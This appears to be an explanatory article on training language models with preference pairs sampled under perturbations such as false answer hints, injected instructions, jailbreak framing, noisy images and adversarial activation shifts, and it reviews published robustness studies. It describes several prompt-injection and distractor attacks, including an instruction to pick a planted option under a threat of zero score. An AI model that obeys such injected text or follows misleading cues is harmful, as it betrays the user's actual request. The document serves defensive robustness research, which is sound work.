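# Preference pairs sampled from a perturbed language model: how to build them and what they teach

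## What these preference pairs are and how training uses them

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. A developer takes a prompt and two responses, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. The responses normally come from a model under ordinary conditions. Some developers instead collect them while something is misleading the model: a false hint in the prompt, an instruction hidden in a web page, noise in an image, or a change to the numbers inside the network. They hope that a model trained on these pairs will keep giving its usual answers when it meets the same disturbance in use.

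*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) includes a four-option question about how inflation affects saving, to which the correct answer is D (it discourages saving). A false hint, "THE ANSWER IS C," is then added to the question. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers the original question with D 80% of the time, C 10%, and A and B 5% each, and that the hint raises C to 60% and lowers D to 30%. A developer who samples ten responses to the hinted question might get six Cs, three Ds and one A. The developer checks them against the answer key and stores one D response and one C response with the hinted question as a preference pair. The D response is the *chosen response* and the C response is the *rejected response*.

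The model is in its *perturbed state* when its prompt, its other input or its activations (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next) have been altered in a way that should not change the right answer. It is in its *clean state* when it does the same task without the alteration. The D and C responses form a *same-state pair* because both came from the perturbed state. If the developer had taken the D response from the plain question and the C response from the hinted one, they would form a *cross-state pair*.

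In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected training data in much this way. They took 3,000 multiple-choice questions and added an irrelevant fifth option, E, with an instruction to select it. Some versions included a threat that any other choice would score zero. Across 12 models, the versions with the threat turned an average of 19.8% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Three judge models then sorted the responses by how far option E had steered them. The researchers used 7,312 responses that rejected or ignored E as preferred examples, and an equal number that E had steered as dispreferred ones. All of these responses came from the perturbed state. The judged pool included responses from several models, whereas the inflation example needs only one.

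### Direct preference optimization

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). In the recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the model itself produces both responses and people label them. People's preferences are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Judge models now often do the labelling. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had another language model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Other datasets draw the two responses from different models or different people, as the survey of common datasets in *DCRM* (2025) shows.

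Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the training method that most of the work on perturbed pairs uses. It grew out of an older method with two steps. Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x, y)$, and then trained the language model to produce responses with high scores. The link between scores and labels was the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

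$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the second step, a penalty of strength $\beta$ kept the language model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues began from the known solution to this second step. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

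$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The separate reward model is then unnecessary, and the language model $\pi_\theta$ can learn from the pairs directly by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

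Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word pieces in which the model writes. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is a response's score without the constant that cancels. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was in the reference model and negative if less likely. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default.

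The loss for the inflation pair is easy to calculate if each response is treated as only its final letter. Before training, the model and the reference model both give D a probability of 0.30 and C a probability of 0.60 on the hinted question, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training swaps the two probabilities. The implicit rewards become $0.1 \times \log 2 = 0.069$ for D and $-0.069$ for C, a difference of 0.139, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.139) = 0.626$. The drop is small because $\beta$ is small and the response is one letter long. In a response of a hundred tokens, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.1 raises the implicit reward by 1.

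The gradient shows what each update does to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the last bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. The factor in front of the bracket scales the pair's effect on the update. For the inflation pair, that factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.465 by the time the probabilities have swapped. It would rise above 0.5 if the model came to favour C more than the reference model does. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the likelihood of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this factor, the model degenerated into repeating a single word on a summarization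 task.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. If D fell from 0.30 to 0.15 while C fell from 0.60 to 0.075, the loss would again be 0.626, although the correct answer had become half as likely and most of the probability had moved to answers outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability in real training, while responses absent from the data gain it. A falling loss on perturbed pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model now gives the right answer under the perturbation.

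### Where the perturbation sits

Researchers have disturbed models in several ways. A misleading hint points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives the example "I believe the answer is B." An injected instruction is a command that an attacker hides in material the model should treat as data, such as an email or a web page. Adversarial framing, the usual form of a jailbreak, wraps a request the model would refuse in role-play or some other pretext without changing its intent. A degraded image contains noise, which is either random or found by searching for the pattern that misleads the model most. Researchers have also left the prompt unchanged and directly altered the model's activations, which are its internal numbers. Some perturbations span a whole conversation.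 For example, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) includes conversations in which the user becomes hostile over several turns.

For any disturbance, the developer must decide separately whether to apply it when sampling the chosen response, when sampling the rejected response, and when computing the loss. The third decision is easy to overlook, but the prompt $x$ in the loss need not be the one that produced the responses. In the inflation example, the hint is present at all three points.

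Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the best-known cross-state arrangement in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. It was a DPO baseline for *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond to a perturbed prompt as it does to the clean one. They sampled the chosen response on the clean prompt and the rejected response on the perturbed one, and computed the loss on the perturbed prompt. Their hints were user opinions, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) built similar pairs for a model that writes consensus statements from people's opinions on a policy question. It replaced one opinion with an injected instruction, used the original statement as the chosen response and the "polluted" one as the rejected response, and trained on the injected prompt.

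Researchers can also train a model against an attack without sampling its responses under that attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a recipe and supplies the name of a dish, "Omelette", as data. An attacker adds a question about the origins of yoga to that data. The chosen response is the model's answer to the recipe request alone, and the rejected response is its answer to the yoga question alone. The prompt containing both is used only in the loss, so this method yields a pair whether or not the model would resist the attack.

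| Type of pair | Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Prompt in the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-state | Perturbed state | Perturbed state | Perturbed | The D and C answers to the hinted inflation question |
| Cross-state | Clean state | Perturbed state | Perturbed | Irpan and colleagues: an answer without the user's opinion against one with it |
| Both clean, scored on the perturbed prompt | Clean state | Clean state | Perturbed | Chen and colleagues: a recipe against an answer about yoga |

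Published work does not always fit these rows. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used jailbreak templates to produce some of its rejected responses, but it drew candidates from five different models, so the two responses in a pair may come from different models as well as different states. In *G-Zero* (2026), the altered prompt contains a helpful hint, and the response sampled with the hint is the chosen one.

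Work on images shows how much the third decision matters. *P$^2$-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the rejected response from an image with added noise and the chosen response from the original image, refined the chosen response further, and computed the loss for both on the original image. This trains the model to avoid, when shown a clear image, what it would write about a noisy one, so any robustness to noise has to carry over from training on clear images. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scored the chosen response on the clean image and the rejected response on the attacked one. The loss then contains two different inputs, so the constant $Z(x)$ no longer cancels and the derivation from the Bradley-Terry model does not strictly apply. That loss also has no term that makes the right answer more likely on the attacked image. Liu and colleagues found that it preserved performance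 on clean images without adding much robustness, and they introduced a second loss that trains the model to give the chosen response to the attacked image.

Training can also perturb only one of the two models when computing the loss. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) describes a version in which the model being trained receives a perturbed image or perturbed activations while the reference model receives clean input. The penalty then keeps the perturbed model close to the reference model's behaviour on clean input, whereas ordinary DPO on a perturbed prompt would keep it close to the reference model's misled behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), the researchers took both responses from an existing dataset and perturbed the activations only while computing the loss.

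### Invariance and surface cues

*Invariance* is the property that most of this work is after. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the perturbed one and $a$ any possible answer. A model is invariant to the perturbation if

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{x}) = \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every } a$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses that arrive at answer $a$, however their explanations are worded. In the inflation example, an invariant model would answer D 80% of the time and C 10% on both the hinted and the plain question. Invariance doesn't require correct answers, so a model that chose C every time, with or without the hint, would be perfectly invariant. Irpan and colleagues note that their kind of training could make a model consistently unsafe. They kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely in its clean state.

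Han and colleagues define an invariance rate as the probability that an answer to the clean prompt and an answer to the perturbed prompt agree. The model in the example would score only 0.655 even if the hint had no effect, because its answers to the same prompt vary. They also report how much the hint raises the probability of the wrong answer it suggests. This increase is 0.60 minus 0.10, or 0.50, for the untrained model in the example and zero for an invariant model.

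DPO does not aim at this equality directly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the distribution that minimizes the loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Responses that are equally common among the preferred and rejected responses keep their reference weights relative to each other, which is why the choice of sampling state affects what the model can learn. With unfiltered cross-state pairs, $\pi_w$ is the clean distribution and $\pi_l$ the perturbed one. If the loss is computed on the perturbed prompt, the formula with $\beta = 1$ returns exactly the clean distribution, which is invariance. With the usual $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to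 the tenth power, and D ends up above 99.9%. Same-state pairs that always prefer a D to a C don't produce a minimum at 80% either, since the loss keeps falling as D approaches certainty. In practice developers stop well before the minimum, but the trained model's final distribution still depends on $\beta$ and the length of training as well as on the pairs.

A more serious gap between the loss and the goal is that a model can reach the same loss by learning a *surface cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it, such as position, length, style or a stock phrase. In the inflation pair, the hint names the rejected answer, so a second model could learn to give the named option 10% and divide the rest among the other options in their usual proportions. On the hinted question, both this model and the invariant model give D 80%, C 10%, and A and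 B 5% each, so both have a DPO loss of 0.564. If the hint is changed to "THE ANSWER IS D.", the invariant model still gives D 80%, but the rule-following model gives D 10% and C 45%. More training data won't separate the two models if every hint in it is false.

A test set of false hints has the same limitation. It also can't distinguish a model that ignores hints from one that judges whether they are right. Gupta and colleagues make this point about the usual evaluations of consistency training.

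Chen and colleagues found a surface cue of this sort in a real system. An earlier recipe had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, and a model trained that way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the user's own request often came last, and the model completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks. A model trained with about half of the injections moved to the beginning completed 84.5%. Attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 0% of the time against the first model and 1.9% against the second, so it was hard to tell from the attack results alone that the first model had learned the wrong rule.

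Developers can try to remove the correlation between cue and label when they build the pairs. The LLM-jp-4 developers discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses two pairs for each trivia question, one in which the user states a wrong opinion and one in which the user states the right one, so the chosen response disagrees with the user in only half of the pairs.

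Balanced pairs of this kind penalize the rule about hints, but they do not specifically favour invariance. Suppose that the untrained model answers D 95% of the time and C 3% when the hint correctly names D, and that a developer adds a pair with D chosen and C rejected. The loss on that pair is 0.97 for the rule-following model, 0.76 for the invariant model and 0.69 for the untrained model, which usually gives the hinted answer. The pair therefore favours a model that gives true hints some weight over an invariant model, which gives them none.

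## Choosing the state in which each response is sampled

Balancing true and false hints deals with a cue the developer already knows about. Perturbations also change a model's tone, length and phrasing, often in ways nobody has thought to balance, and these changes can predict the label too. How well they predict it depends largely on the state in which the developer samples each response.

### What cancels within a pair

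The effect is easiest to see in a log-linear model. Such a model describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, multiplies them by weights $\theta$, and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of the total:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y'))}$$

One feature might be whether the answer is correct, and another whether the response contains a hedging phrase. The gradient of a response's log-probability is its own features minus the model's average features on that prompt:

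$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y')\big]$$

DPO subtracts this gradient for the rejected response from the same gradient for the chosen one. The average depends only on the prompt, so it drops out, and each pair moves the weights by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

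A feature that has the same value in both responses contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model hedges in 10% of its clean responses, 80% of its correct perturbed responses and 95% of its wrong perturbed responses. The hint makes it hedge whether or not it gets the answer right. The hedging feature is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not. In cross-state pairs, with a clean response chosen and a wrong perturbed response rejected, the mean difference on this feature (chosen minus rejected) is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85. In same-state pairs, where the chosen response is a correct perturbed one, it is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. If every chosen response is correct, the mean difference on correctness is 1 for both kinds of pair.

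If the two responses are independent draws, 85.5% of the cross-state pairs have hedging only in the rejected response, so a model could rank most pairs correctly by using the phrase as a shortcut. Among the same-state pairs, 19% have hedging only in the rejected response and 4% only in the chosen one. The other 77% don't differ in hedging, so they teach the model nothing about it. Same-state sampling reduces the shortcut to less than a fifth of its size but doesn't remove it.

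The shortcut can even improve test results. Suppose training raises the weight on correctness by 2 and lowers the weight on hedging proportionally, by 1.7 for cross-state pairs and 0.3 for same-state pairs. A model that initially answered 30% of hinted questions correctly would then reach 83% with cross-state pairs and 77% with same-state pairs. Cross-state training does better here because avoiding the phrase also avoids wrong answers. Now suppose a new kind of hint reverses the association, so that the untrained model hedges in 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Accuracy would be 67% after cross-state training and 75% after same-state training, so the model that scored higher on the original hints would do worse on the new ones.

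Cross-state pairs become riskier if the developer uses the state as the label and doesn't check the answers. In the inflation example, the model is correct 80% of the time in the clean state and 30% in the perturbed state. The mean difference on correctness falls from 1 to 0.5, while the difference on hedging is still about −0.8. In 24% of the pairs, both responses are correct, so they can differ only in features such as style.

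Real networks are not log-linear, because training changes their features as well as their weights, but a looser version of the result still holds. Zhang and colleagues, who developed P$^2$-DPO for models that read images, show that if the gradient varies smoothly with the response, two similar responses have similar gradients, which largely cancel and produce a small update. They regard this as a weakness and argue that pairing a response from a clear image with one from a degraded image should produce a larger update to the parameters that process visual information. Their argument assumes larger gradients for responses that depend more on the image, and it concerns the size of the update more than its direction. In the hedging example, the mean feature difference is about 30% longer for cross-state pairs (1.31 against 1.01), and all the extra length comes from hedging.

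Similar responses make training more vulnerable to wrong labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) reports that training tolerates a higher share of mislabelled pairs when the model's internal representations of the preference data are further apart. When they are close together, the decline in performance becomes nearly linear at a lower share of wrong labels. The benefit of separation eventually levels off. These experiments used preferences about personas, so applying the results to same-state pairs is an inference, but they suggest that same-state pairs need more accurate labels.

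### What a loss on perturbed prompts leaves open

If both responses in a same-state pair come from the perturbed state and the developer computes the DPO loss only on the perturbed prompt, two models that behave identically on perturbed prompts have the same loss, however much they differ on clean ones. For example, a model that answers D 80% of the time on both versions of the inflation question can have the same loss as one that answers D 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Training on perturbed prompts does change clean behaviour, and may improve it, because the same weights process both. But the loss does not require that change, so these pairs cannot by themselves require invariance.

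Cross-state pairs scored on the perturbed prompt have much the same limitation. Their chosen responses reflect the clean distribution only as it was when the developer sampled them. If training later shifts the model's clean behaviour, the loss does not change.

Adding a separate DPO term for the clean prompt doesn't tie the model's behaviour on one prompt to its behaviour on the other. Each term increases its own margin $\Delta(x) = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses on prompt $x$. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how this margin changed when they removed a helpful caption from a question about an image. They wanted the margin to be larger with the caption, but after training with DPO and two of its variants, the differences clustered near zero.

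The margin measures change from the reference model, so a difference of zero means that training has multiplied the odds on both inputs by the same factor. This does not by itself make the model invariant. In the inflation example, the odds of D over C start at 8 to 1 on the plain question and 1 to 2 on the hinted one. If training multiplies both by 16, they become 128 to 1 and 8 to 1. The model is now right more often on both questions, but the odds still differ by a factor of 16, as they did before training.

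Ko and colleagues also tested separate losses directly, using preference pairs from an existing dataset. Adding a DPO loss on the input without the caption raised the rate of responses with invented objects on Object HalBench, an image-description test, from 5.9% to 7.1% for one model and from 2.5% to 3.3% for another. Adding a further term that rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it lowered the rates to 4.8% and 1.6%. This term connects the two inputs, but it is meant to make the model use a caption rather than ignore a disturbance.

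Another way to connect two inputs is to penalize the squared difference between their margins. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, did this for pairs of similar images. Each image's preferred response served as the rejected response for the other image. Without the penalty, the hallucination rate on one benchmark rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, while accuracy on another barely changed. Applying the same penalty to a clean and a perturbed prompt would preserve the gap in odds that the reference model already had between them. To close that gap, the penalty would have to compare the trained model's log-odds on the two prompts without subtracting the reference model's.

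### Sampling from clean and perturbed inputs together

Developers can also put responses from both states into one pool and choose which to pair by quality. Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *RemoteShield* for a model that answers questions about satellite images. Their training set had about 20,000 examples of three tasks: classifying a scene, answering a question about it, and visual grounding (drawing a box around the object a query describes). They added synthetic cloud and fog to the images and had a language model rewrite the queries in four styles: casual speech, long-winded conversation, shorthand notes, and requests shaped by a role or by time pressure. People checked every rewritten query and corrected those whose meaning had changed.

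Each example then had four input conditions: both parts clean, only the image perturbed, only the query perturbed, and both perturbed. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced several responses under each condition, and Min and colleagues scored them all against the same reference answer. For answers in words, a response scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For counts, the score fell as the relative error grew. An answer of 9 where the truth was 10 scored $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$, and an error above 50% scored zero. For boxes, the score was the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

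The highest-scoring response in the pool was chosen and the lowest-scoring one was rejected. DPO used this pair twice, once with the fully clean input and once with the input in which both parts were perturbed. The two intermediate conditions supplied responses to the pool but did not appear in the loss. The two responses in a pair could come from the same state or from different states, and the chosen one could even come from a foggy image and the rejected one from the clear image. Min and colleagues do not report how often each combination occurred. In a pool like this, the sampling state can make a trait such as hedging predict the label only if chosen and rejected responses come from the states in different proportions.

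The trained model was more accurate than the starting model on all three tasks. With perturbed inputs, accuracy rose from 63.33% to 70.73% on scene classification, from 58.34% to 86.65% on question answering, and from 49.35% to 64.40% on grounding, where a box counts as correct if its overlap score is at least 0.5. The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy shrank from 13.04 to 2.82 percentage points on question answering. It fell only slightly on the other two tasks, from 4.90 to 4.40 points on scene classification and from 4.60 to 4.10 on grounding.

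Min and colleagues mainly report the relative drop, which is this gap divided by clean accuracy. On grounding, it fell from 8.53% to 5.99%, mostly because clean accuracy rose from 53.95% to 68.50%. If the gap had stayed at 4.60 points, that rise alone would have lowered the relative drop to 6.72%.

They then tested the sampling choice on the grounding task by restricting the pool. In the table below, agreement is the average overlap between five boxes sampled on the clean input and five sampled on the perturbed input.

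| Source of candidate responses | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Reported relative drop (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 53.95 | 49.35 | 4.60 | 8.53 | 59.34 |
| Clean inputs only | 63.55 | 56.75 | 6.80 | 10.70 | 64.26 |
| Perturbed inputs only | 64.65 | 57.10 | 7.55 | 10.29 | 62.79 |
| All four conditions, one response each | 67.00 | 60.65 | 6.35 | 9.48 | 61.83 |
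| All four conditions, several responses each | 68.50 | 64.40 | 4.10 | 5.99 | 65.86 |

The figures for perturbed-only sampling contain an error. A clean accuracy of 64.65% and a perturbed accuracy of 57.10% give a relative drop of 11.68%, not the reported 10.29%. The reported drop would be right if clean accuracy were 63.65% or perturbed accuracy were 58.00%. In either case, the gap between clean and perturbed accuracy is wider than the starting model's.

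Perturbed-only sampling raised perturbed accuracy by 7.75 points and clean accuracy by 10.70, so the gap between them widened. A plausible explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses differed mostly in how well the box fitted the object. Learning to draw better boxes helps on any image, and may help most when fog doesn't hide the object. The restricted versions seem to have changed only the pool and kept both the clean and the perturbed input in the loss. If so, their results also show that two separate loss terms don't keep clean and perturbed accuracy close together.

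The two restricted versions performed almost identically. Their perturbed accuracies differ by 0.35 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.1 points for each accuracy on the 2,000 test examples. The full method beat both by more than seven points, which is too large a gap for sampling error to explain, but mixing the states may not be the cause.

Pool size is a possible confound, because a larger pool tends to have a better best response and a worse worst one. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected difference between best and worst would be 0.60 with four responses and 0.88 with sixteen. The full method draws from four conditions, but the main text of the paper doesn't give the number of responses per condition or the pool sizes of the restricted versions. The version with one response per condition is a partial check, since it had only four candidates and still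 beat both restricted versions by more than three points. If the restricted versions drew at least four responses each, pool size cannot explain the whole advantage of mixing. Pool size does seem to matter, though, since drawing several responses per condition instead of one added 3.75 points.

The score gap within pairs is a second possible confound, even with pools of equal size. A mixed pool probably contains strong responses to clear images and weak ones to foggy images, so its best and worst responses will usually be further apart. Larger quality differences could improve training whatever state the responses came from. Min and colleagues do not report the score gaps. Their ablation cannot separate these explanations, but a comparison with equal pool sizes and matched score gaps could.

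Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave a perturbed accuracy of 58.20% and a gap of 3.95 points between clean and perturbed accuracy, slightly smaller than the full method's gap. The rejected responses therefore seem to have improved accuracy without narrowing the gap. A small relative drop can mean that the model has become worse on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples produced the lowest relative drop in any of the grounding ablations, 5.58%, but left both accuracies below the starting model's.

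Min and colleagues also tested the trained model on a disturbance absent from training, replacing some English letters in the queries with Cyrillic lookalikes. The model scored 67.20% on grounding, above both the starting model and the one fine-tuned on mixed data. This is evidence that the training did more than teach the model to recognize the four query styles. The test is mild, however, because lookalike letters don't suggest a wrong answer. The model did about as well with them as with very faint fog.

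Results with heavier fog are less encouraging. As fog strength rose from 0.10 to 0.85, the starting model's accuracy fell from 53.85% to 35.70% and the trained model's from 68.85% to 50.60%. Min and colleagues describe the trained model's decline as more gradual, which is true in relative terms, but the two models lost almost the same number of percentage points (18.15 and 18.25).

### Pairs from altered images

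Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, sampled both responses on the same altered image. Their method targets a common error in which a model describing an image mentions an absent object because such scenes usually contain it, such as a sink in a kitchen. They masked an object in a photograph until a separate object detector could no longer find it. They then asked the model for ten descriptions and kept the image if at least five still mentioned the object.

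The same model then wrote both the chosen and the rejected response for that masked image, and the loss used that image for both. The detector labeled the responses by checking whether each object they mentioned was visible. Both responses were sampled in a single state, but they are not quite a same-state pair in the sense used so far, because masking an object changes the right answer. A correct description should mention the sink for the original photograph but not for the masked one. The training aims to make the model follow the image more closely, whereas invariance would mean giving both images the same description.

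Yang and colleagues built the pairs sentence by sentence. The two responses have an identical opening $p$ and diverge in one sentence, $s_w$ or $s_l$. A language model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, so the opening cancels exactly:

$$\log \pi_\theta(p, s_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(p, s_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, p)$$

This holds for any such model, log-linear or not. After training on these pairs, 4.0% of responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 12.5% after training on pairs of whole responses and 52.7% before training. The sentence-level method also produces more pairs per image, so cancellation may not explain the entire difference.

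On a separate benchmark of masked images, training reduced how often the model's descriptions mentioned the missing object from 68.6% to 18.8%. Selecting misleading images mattered more here than on Object HalBench. Masking objects at random, without checking whether the model still mentioned them, lowered the rate to 37.2% on the masked images and 9.3% on Object HalBench, which was about 63% and 89% of the improvement from selected images. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than three points, if at all. None of the hallucination rates accounts for real objects that a description leaves out, so a model could also have improved on them by listing fewer objects.

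The robustness pairs in P$^2$-DPO are cross-state pairs, in which the rejected response is sampled with a noisy copy of the image as input. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss in two ways. In their theoretical appendix, it scores both responses on the original image, but in the method itself it scores both on the noisy one, and so trains the model directly on the input that misleads it.

The chosen response is not an ordinary clean sample. At each token, the researchers combined the model's scores for the possible next tokens on the two images:

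$$(1 + \lambda)\,\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\text{score}_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

This favours words that the clear image makes more likely than the noisy one does. It should reduce errors caused by noise, but it also exaggerates every other difference between the states. If a phrase depended on a single token and noise raised the phrase's probability from 10% to 90%, the formula would lower it to about 7% in the chosen response.

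The method assumes that the response from the better image is the better response. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having another model compare their 5,733 pairs with human-written good and bad answers. It judged 510 pairs invalid, about one in eleven, though these are mostly harmless if the rest are sound. Their filter, which used only the model's own probabilities, removed 236 of the 510.

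They trained on the robustness pairs and a second set, in which the chosen response came from an image with an added close-up of the relevant region and the rejected one from an image with that region partly erased. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 85.10 to 87.44. With moderate noise added to the test images, the trained model led the original by more than 4 points, compared with 2.34 on clean images. Both training and testing used random Gaussian noise, so this does not show resistance to other kinds of degradation.

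Removing the robustness pairs lowered the POPE score from 87.42 to 85.27, and removing the close-up pairs lowered it to 85.84. Both sets therefore helped general performance. These comparisons used the ordinary benchmarks, not the noise test, so they don't show which set made the model more resistant to noise.

### When each choice is defensible

Same-state pairs are a good choice when the model still gives both right and wrong answers under the perturbation and the developer can label them reliably. If it is right with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include at least one answer of each kind is

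$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and ten samples, this is 97%. With $p = 0.01$ it is about 10%, and reaching 63% would take a hundred samples. Most correct answers stayed correct when OI-Bench added its distracting option, so same-state pairs were practical there. Against a stronger attack, most of the usable pairs will come from prompts where the attack is weak, and the model will get little training on the prompts where the attack is strongest.

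Cross-state pairs avoid this shortage because they don't require the model to respond correctly under attack. They suit cases where the ideal response to the perturbed prompt is the one the model would give to the clean prompt, such as a plain refusal of a disguised harmful request. The developer should still check that the chosen response is right and the rejected one wrong, and compare their length and phrasing. Meta-SecAlign instead samples both responses in clean states.

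A mixed pool makes sense when the developer can score every response on the same scale using a reference answer. It offers more candidates and doesn't tie the label to one state. RemoteShield's results justify trying it, but they don't prove that it works better than a single-state pool of equal size. With either pool, including the clean prompt in the loss directly encourages the model to preserve its clean performance.

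There are fewer states to choose from when altering the input changes the right answer. A description sampled from the original photograph would mention the object that Yang and colleagues masked, so it could not be the chosen response for the masked image. Both responses then have to fit the altered input, and the simplest way to get them is to sample both from the model when it is given that input.

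## Perturbing the model's internal activations during training

A false hint or a foggy image reaches a model through its input. Developers can also leave the input alone and disturb the activations directly. Activations are continuous numbers, so gradients can guide a search for the disturbance that does the most damage. The developer fixes the text of both responses before training, and the disturbance changes only the probabilities that the model gives them. Neither response has to come from the perturbed state. (Text sampled under altered activations would be off-policy once the developer removed the alteration.)

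### Finding a disturbance and training against it

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* combined this idea with DPO in 2024. Let $\delta$ be a vector added to the activations at the positions of the prompt's tokens, and let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\delta)$ be the probability of a response with that vector in place. The DPO margin becomes

$$\Delta_\delta(x) = \hat r_{\theta,\delta}(x,y_w) - \hat r_{\theta,\delta}(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r_{\theta,\delta}(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\delta) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

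The perturbation affects only the numerator of this ratio, which comes from the model being trained. The denominator comes from the reference model, which always runs without perturbation.

Each training step has two parts. The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the disturbance that minimizes the DPO loss with the labels swapped, so that it favours the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta) = -\log \sigma\big(-\Delta_\delta(x)\big), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

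The outer step then holds the disturbance fixed and updates the weights to favour the chosen response despite it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_\delta(x)\big)$$

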